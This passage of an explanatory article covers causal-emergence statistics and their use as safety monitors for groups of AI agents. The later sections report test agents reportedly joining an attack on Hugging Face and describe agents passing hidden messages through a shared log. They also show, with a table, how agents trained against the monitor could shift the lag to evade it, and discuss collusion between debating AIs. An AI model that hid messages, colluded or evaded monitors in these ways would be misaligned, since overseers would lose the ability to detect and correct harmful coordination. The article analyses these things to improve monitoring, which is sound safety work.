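The Bonferroni correction also requires many surrogates. With 1,000 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, but testing 1,000 candidates requires a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which takes about 20,000 surrogates. The correction is too strict when candidates overlap, as parity and the number of ones do.

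To avoid both difficulties, the analyst can score the whole list on each surrogate, keep only the best score from each, and check whether the best real score exceeds at least 95% of these surrogate scores. This comparison is fair because the real and surrogate winners are picked from the same list, so chance can inflate their scores equally. The method also works for a neural network, which has no countable list of candidates, but the analyst then has to retrain the network on every surrogate.

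Combining several independent recordings can strengthen a result that no single recording establishes. Riedl combined the p-values from separately simulated groups using Fisher's method, which tests whether the p-values, taken together, are lower than expected by chance. The method requires the groups to be independent, and Riedl's groups shared neither random seeds nor targets.

### Searching first and testing afterwards

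An analyst with no candidate in mind can still run a fair test by searching one part of the data and testing on another. The analyst can search the first part without restriction, then fix V, including any bin boundaries and scaling factors, and score it once on the second part. V counts as pre-specified in that test because it was fixed before the second part was used.

The best of the 1,000 noise candidates shows why testing on new data works. It scored about 0.008 bits on the data used to select it. On 1,000 new samples, its expected score falls to 0.0007 bits, and its actual score has a 5% chance of exceeding the single-candidate threshold of 0.0028 bits.

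The test data must be independent of the training data. Brain signals change slowly, so if the analyst splits moments between the two at random, each test moment will closely resemble a nearby training moment. Testing on a separate session, animal or system is safer. The macaque decoder passed a held-out test of this general kind. For learned variables, freezing the encoder and retraining the critics guards against badly trained critics. It guards against an encoder that scored well by chance only if the critics also get new data. If the analyst adjusts V after a poor result and tests again on the same recording, that recording has become training data.

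Splitting the data controls false alarms, but it doesn't replace prior knowledge of which candidates to test. Suppose the real variable from the first table, with its 0.005 bits, is hidden among 999 noise candidates. If the analyst searches on 500 samples and saves the other 500 for testing, the real variable will rank first in the search only about one time in fifteen. Testing several of the top candidates on the saved samples improves the odds of finding it, but requires a modest correction for multiple testing.

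A successful test on new data makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the analyst chose the right objective or the right parts. In the parity system, majority will pass in every new recording, the number of ones will keep tying with parity, and no variable will pass if the engineer records parity as one of the parts. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to report the alternatives, which can reveal whether a result depends on these choices. They point out that Riedl's study tried three targets for its predictions, and that a study of language models looked for synergy among two kinds of component.

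### What naming in advance can miss

A list made in advance contains only variables that somebody thought of. An engineer who names only majority can follow every step and never learn about parity. McSharry and colleagues describe identifying macroscopic variables as "often more an art than a science" and say it depends heavily on prior knowledge and expectations. For example, their own search found a six-bit parity that they had not planned.

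In exploratory analysis, the analyst searches widely, changes methods along the way and looks at anything that seems odd, then labels the published result "exploratory" and reports how much was tried. A high score at this stage is a reason to run a test, but its p-value should carry little weight because nobody can say how many other results would have seemed equally interesting.

One project can include both kinds of work. Papadopoulos and Psannis compared possible remedies in small sweeps of 10 seeds and 200 pairs. These sweeps could distinguish a false-alarm rate of 100% from one of 5%, but not 6% from 5%. They measured the remedies they recommend on 100 seeds and 2,000 pairs. Researchers looking for a macro-variable could likewise run small searches over many candidates and a large, careful test of the few that remain.

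### A checklist for published claims

- Did the researchers choose V before seeing the test data, and is there a dated record or an earlier paper that shows it?
- Could another laboratory compute V from the description alone?
- Do the researchers give reasons for the parts, the lag and the estimator, and results for at least one alternative?
- How many candidates, lags and settings did they try, and did they correct for all of them?
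- Did they test V on a separate recording, and only once?
- Which surrogates did they use, and could drift or slow change alone explain the difference?
- How did a plausible rival and a meaningless control score?
- If Ψ is negative, do they treat it as inconclusive?
- Does the evidence match the claim? Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting emergence from locating it, identifying its causes, controlling it and using it for prediction, and a positive score on its own supports only detection.

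## Using emergence measures as safety signals for AI systems

Ψ and related measures detect collective behaviour rather than the harmful behaviour a safety monitor has to detect. Interest in using them for safety monitoring comes from a worry about groups of AI agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes the risk that several simple AI systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. For example, agents might combine individually harmless skills to carry out a cyberattack.

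Proposals to use emergence measures as safety signals are tentative. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a mathematical framework and leave its application to AI agents for future work. Riedl describes coordination as relevant to the reliability of groups of language models. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin hope their results will help researchers train better agents. None of the three papers tests whether an emergence score gives warning of harm.

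Effective information is hard to apply to all but the smallest AI systems. Hoel demonstrates his 2025 theory on small systems, such as those with eight states. A neural-network layer of 64 on/off units has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states. The two experimental studies below use information measures from the family that Rosas and colleagues started.

Causal emergence is also different from the "emergent abilities" of large language models, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. For example, scores on an arithmetic test may jump from near zero to high. Those results compare different models on the same test, while causal emergence compares a whole with its parts in one running system. Scores could jump without any change in Ψ, and a high Ψ doesn't imply any ability, since even two light switches can have one.

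### Emergence and reward during training

Pigozzi and Levin trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The six tasks ranged from keeping a pole upright to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used two learning algorithms and two network designs for each task and repeated every combination ten times, which made 240 training runs. They recorded ten test episodes at each of 21 points in every run, or 50,400 in all.

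The researchers did not name a macro-variable. They treated the 64 units in one layer of the network as the parts, but that was too many for a full decomposition. So they used a clustering method to divide the units into two groups according to how much information they shared, and averaged the activity within each group. They then computed the emergence capacity of this two-part system over one time step. The result covers only what the two averages carry together, so it can miss a pattern that depends on individual units. The formulas also rely on correlations, so they would miss a relationship like parity.

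The main result is that the emergence score helped predict an agent's final reward. The predictions came from a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, using measurements from the first 20% of training. In all six tasks, the emergence score predicted the reward better than any one of five standard measures of the layer's activity, such as its entropy. Together, the five standard measures predicted better than the emergence score in four tasks, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding the emergence score to the five improved the predictions in three tasks and did not worsen them in the others.

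The comparison leaves out the most obvious predictor, the reward the agent earned in the first 20% of training, which anyone training an agent would have. The 40 runs for each task also mixed algorithms and network designs, so the forest may partly have learned to identify which algorithm was running.

Pigozzi and Levin use "alignment" in their paper's title to mean the match between the direction in which the emergence score changes overall during training and the direction associated with higher reward. In AI safety, the word usually refers to a system pursuing the goals its designers intend. A value of 1 means that the two directions agree, and −1 means that they are opposite. The values were between 0.35 and 1.00 in five tasks but −0.95 in Crafter, the most complex. The researchers suggest that agents may spend more time exploring early in that game. The other five tasks would have led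 an operator to expect, wrongly, that the score in Crafter would also move in the direction associated with higher reward.

This study measured performance, but an agent can earn a high reward by harmful means if its programmers define the reward badly. The researchers did not record any harmful behaviour that the score could have predicted, and they say their results cannot show whether emergence drives learning.

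### Coordination among language-model agents

Riedl's guessing game is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, because several language-model agents act at once. The main experiment had 600 groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In 200 groups, the agents received only the rules. In another 200, each agent also had a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the last 200, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might do. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group.

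Riedl used the group's error as V and compared each group's Ψ with values from shuffled copies of its game. About 3.5% of the groups (roughly 21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Yet combining all the groups' p-values by Fisher's method gave overwhelming evidence of emergence. Both results can hold if many groups scored slightly higher than their shuffled copies and few scored much higher. The combined result is a useful finding about such groups in general, but a monitor applying this test to a single group would raise an alarm no more often than it would for agents with no coordination.

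Ψ also did not single out the groups that showed the most coordination on other measures. After Riedl removed time trends and corrected for bias, the evidence for a positive Ψ was weakest in the groups told to think about other agents (p = 0.02) and strongest in those given only the rules (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶). He also measured how much information the current guesses of three agents together provide about the group's next error. This was clearly above zero only in the groups told to think about other agents, and even there the third agent added almost no information to the most informative pair. Riedl concludes that the agents had converged on a shared pattern, which made the group stable and its members' information redundant. A measure designed to find synergy is poorly suited to detecting this kind of coordination.

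The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl found comparable evidence of emergence with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, while groups using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting and undershooting the target. The study used one harmless game, so it measured coordination and not danger. Riedl cautions against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since it occurs in very simple systems.

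### What a monitor's reading permits

Suppose three AI agents each write one bit to a shared log at every step, and the bits behave like the three-bit parity system. Parity then has a Ψ of 0.531 bit. The agents might be maintaining an error check, which is a common use of parity in data storage. They might also be passing a message that nobody could find by reading only one agent's entries. The probabilities can be identical in both cases, so no score computed from them can tell the two apart. A positive Ψ shows that V is collective, but finding out what V does requires other evidence.

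Harmless coordination would also produce most of the alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, one involves harmful coordination, 200 involve harmless coordination such as dividing up work, and 799 involve none. A test that detects 80% of coordination of either kind and flags 5% of the runs with no coordination would flag about 201 runs (0.8 + 160 + 40), and only about one in 250 of those would be harmful. Better detection of emergence would hardly help, because even a perfect test would flag 201 runs, 200 of them harmless.

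A negative Ψ is inconclusive, and groups of AI agents are especially likely to produce one. These groups often consist of copies of the same model with similar instructions, so each agent's behaviour carries much the same information. Because Ψ subtracts that shared information once for every agent, a thousand copies carrying out one harmful plan could have a Ψ well below zero.

Central command can also remove emergence. If one agent gives the orders, and its current order predicts V's future as well as V does, subtracting that agent's information is enough to bring Ψ to zero, even though the group could still do just as much damage.

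A monitor gives no evidence about a variable that nobody named. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI test agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. To detect this with Ψ, someone would have had to name a suitable V beforehand, such as the number of supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages. Such a variable is much easier to think of with hindsight.

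The emergence capacity does not require naming a macro-variable V, but a high value does not identify the variable and gives a monitor little to act on. Ordinary memory alone can produce a high value, and AI agents store a great deal. A capacity of zero would be reassuring, but nobody can compute the exact value for hundreds of agents, and the practical substitutes can miss synergy among larger groups.

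### Training against the monitor

Developers with such a monitor might be tempted to train their systems to keep the score low. Suppose they penalise the three agents whenever parity predicts its own next value. The agents could avoid the penalty by repeating the parity from two steps earlier with probability 0.9. If the first two parities are independent, the odd-numbered and even-numbered steps then form two separate sequences.

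| Lag used by the monitor | Ψ of parity before training | Ψ of parity after training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.531 | 0 |
| Two steps | 0.320 | 0.531 |

After training, parity gives more information about the state two steps ahead than it did before, but a monitor that uses only one step would indicate that the coordination had disappeared. The emergence capacity at one step would also be zero. Adding a two-step lag to the monitor would catch this version, but the agents could move to three steps, switch to another combination of their outputs, or start following a leader.

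This example shows that evasion is possible, but it doesn't show that AI agents would learn it. Neither Riedl nor Pigozzi and Levin trained agents against an emergence score. McSharry and colleagues had to guard against a related problem, because their encoder could raise its Ψ by exploiting weak estimators. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the score out of the training objective, but some risk remains because a team that keeps revising a system until the alarms stop is also selecting for behaviour the monitor misses.

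### Looking for goals

Knowing what a group of agents is trying to achieve would be more useful for safety than knowing that one of its variables is collective. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find goals by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

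The main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other one 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenters change that probability to 0.1, choosing right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left.

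The method requires a list of ordinary variables, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also needs a *mechanism variable*, which sets the rule that governs it, such as the chance of slipping. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. The experimenter then cuts causal links to separate goals from means. The mouse stops adapting to the chance of slipping if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means to its goal of getting the cheese.

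Kenton and colleagues' algorithm doesn't require anyone to specify beforehand which variable is the decision and which is the goal. But it is guaranteed to find a decision only if the list of variables includes the goal or a step on the way to it, and if the agent can respond to the experimenter's changes. A harmful goal could go unnoticed if it depends on variables missing from the list. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also raises the objection that the algorithm finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them.

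Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups. They count a group of agents as one collective agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with a single rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, even when someone intervenes on the system's mechanisms.

An *actor-critic* system is a small example. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest, and the critic's only objective is to predict the reward accurately. Suppose the first action earns a reward 20% of the time and the second 70%. The critic learns these probabilities, and the actor chooses the second action. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's ratings swap too, and the actor chooses the first. Neither component's objective is the reward itself, but together they adapt as a reward-seeking agent would. Kenton and colleagues suggested describing the pair as one agent, and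 Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is valid for a one-step version.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country sets its pollution level by a vote. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model of five national agents could predict the new levels. Under median voting, the model's error was 88.6% lower than the error of a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. So how a group combines its members' wishes seems to affect whether it behaves like an agent. But the second figure is hard to interpret, because choosing a citizen at random would make the results difficult to predict under any model.

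| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the method can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ | The parts, the lag and V | V is collective |
| Kenton and colleagues | The variables, their mechanisms and experiments on them | Which variables are decisions and which are goals |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | A detailed model, a simpler model, a mapping between them, a goal and a standard of rationality | The group behaves like one agent pursuing that goal |

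Someone using the third method therefore has to propose the collective agent before testing for it, much as someone using Ψ has to propose V. In the voting example, the researchers fitted the countries' preferences to data, but they had already chosen to treat the countries as the agents and had chosen the general form of the preferences.

Unlike Ψ, this framework can sometimes rule out a proposed collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be an agent, except in a trivial sense, if none of its members' decision rules responds to changes elsewhere in the system. The simpler model must also preserve all the information the group's decision depends on, and every change in that model must correspond to a possible change in the detailed one.

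They suggest using results like this to check for collusion in *debate*, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue against each other. Debaters that change their strategy when their opponent or the rules change don't meet the first condition, so this theorem could not rule out collusion between them.

### Uses that remain defensible

An emergence score such as Ψ can help investigate a hazard that someone has named. Suppose several AI agents set prices for competing shops, and V is the amount by which the average price exceeds the competitive level. An analyst who can compute V can see without Ψ that customers are paying too much, but Ψ can help decide where to look next. If one agent's prices predict V's future as well as V does, that agent's records are a sensible place to start. If Ψ is positive, no single agent's prices carry all the information that V carries about its future, so investigators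 should examine the agents together.

The analyst can follow the usual procedure for a candidate named in advance and add staged cases to measure how well the monitor works. Testers could instruct some groups of agents to keep prices high, instruct others to coordinate on something harmless, and leave the rest alone. The share of each set that the monitor flags would replace the invented rates in the 1,000-run example. Instructed coordination may differ from coordination that develops during training, so a monitor that works on staged cases may not work in use.

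A score can also help people decide which logs to read first. A false alarm then wastes only reading time. In the example of 1,000 runs, a team that chose 20 logs at random to read would have a 2% chance of including the harmful run. Choosing the 20 at random from the flagged runs would raise that chance to about 8%, though the team would still usually miss the harmful run. Ranking the flagged runs by signs more specific to harm, such as attempts to reach forbidden systems, could improve the odds further.

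Riedl's results suggest comparing batches of runs, since single groups gave little evidence and 200 groups together gave a good deal. A developer could compare 200 runs from before and after a change to the agents' instructions, and have someone read a sample of the logs if the scores shift. A fall deserves attention as well as a rise, because agents that begin to behave alike can push Ψ down. If the scores don't shift, the new version still needs all the usual safety checks.
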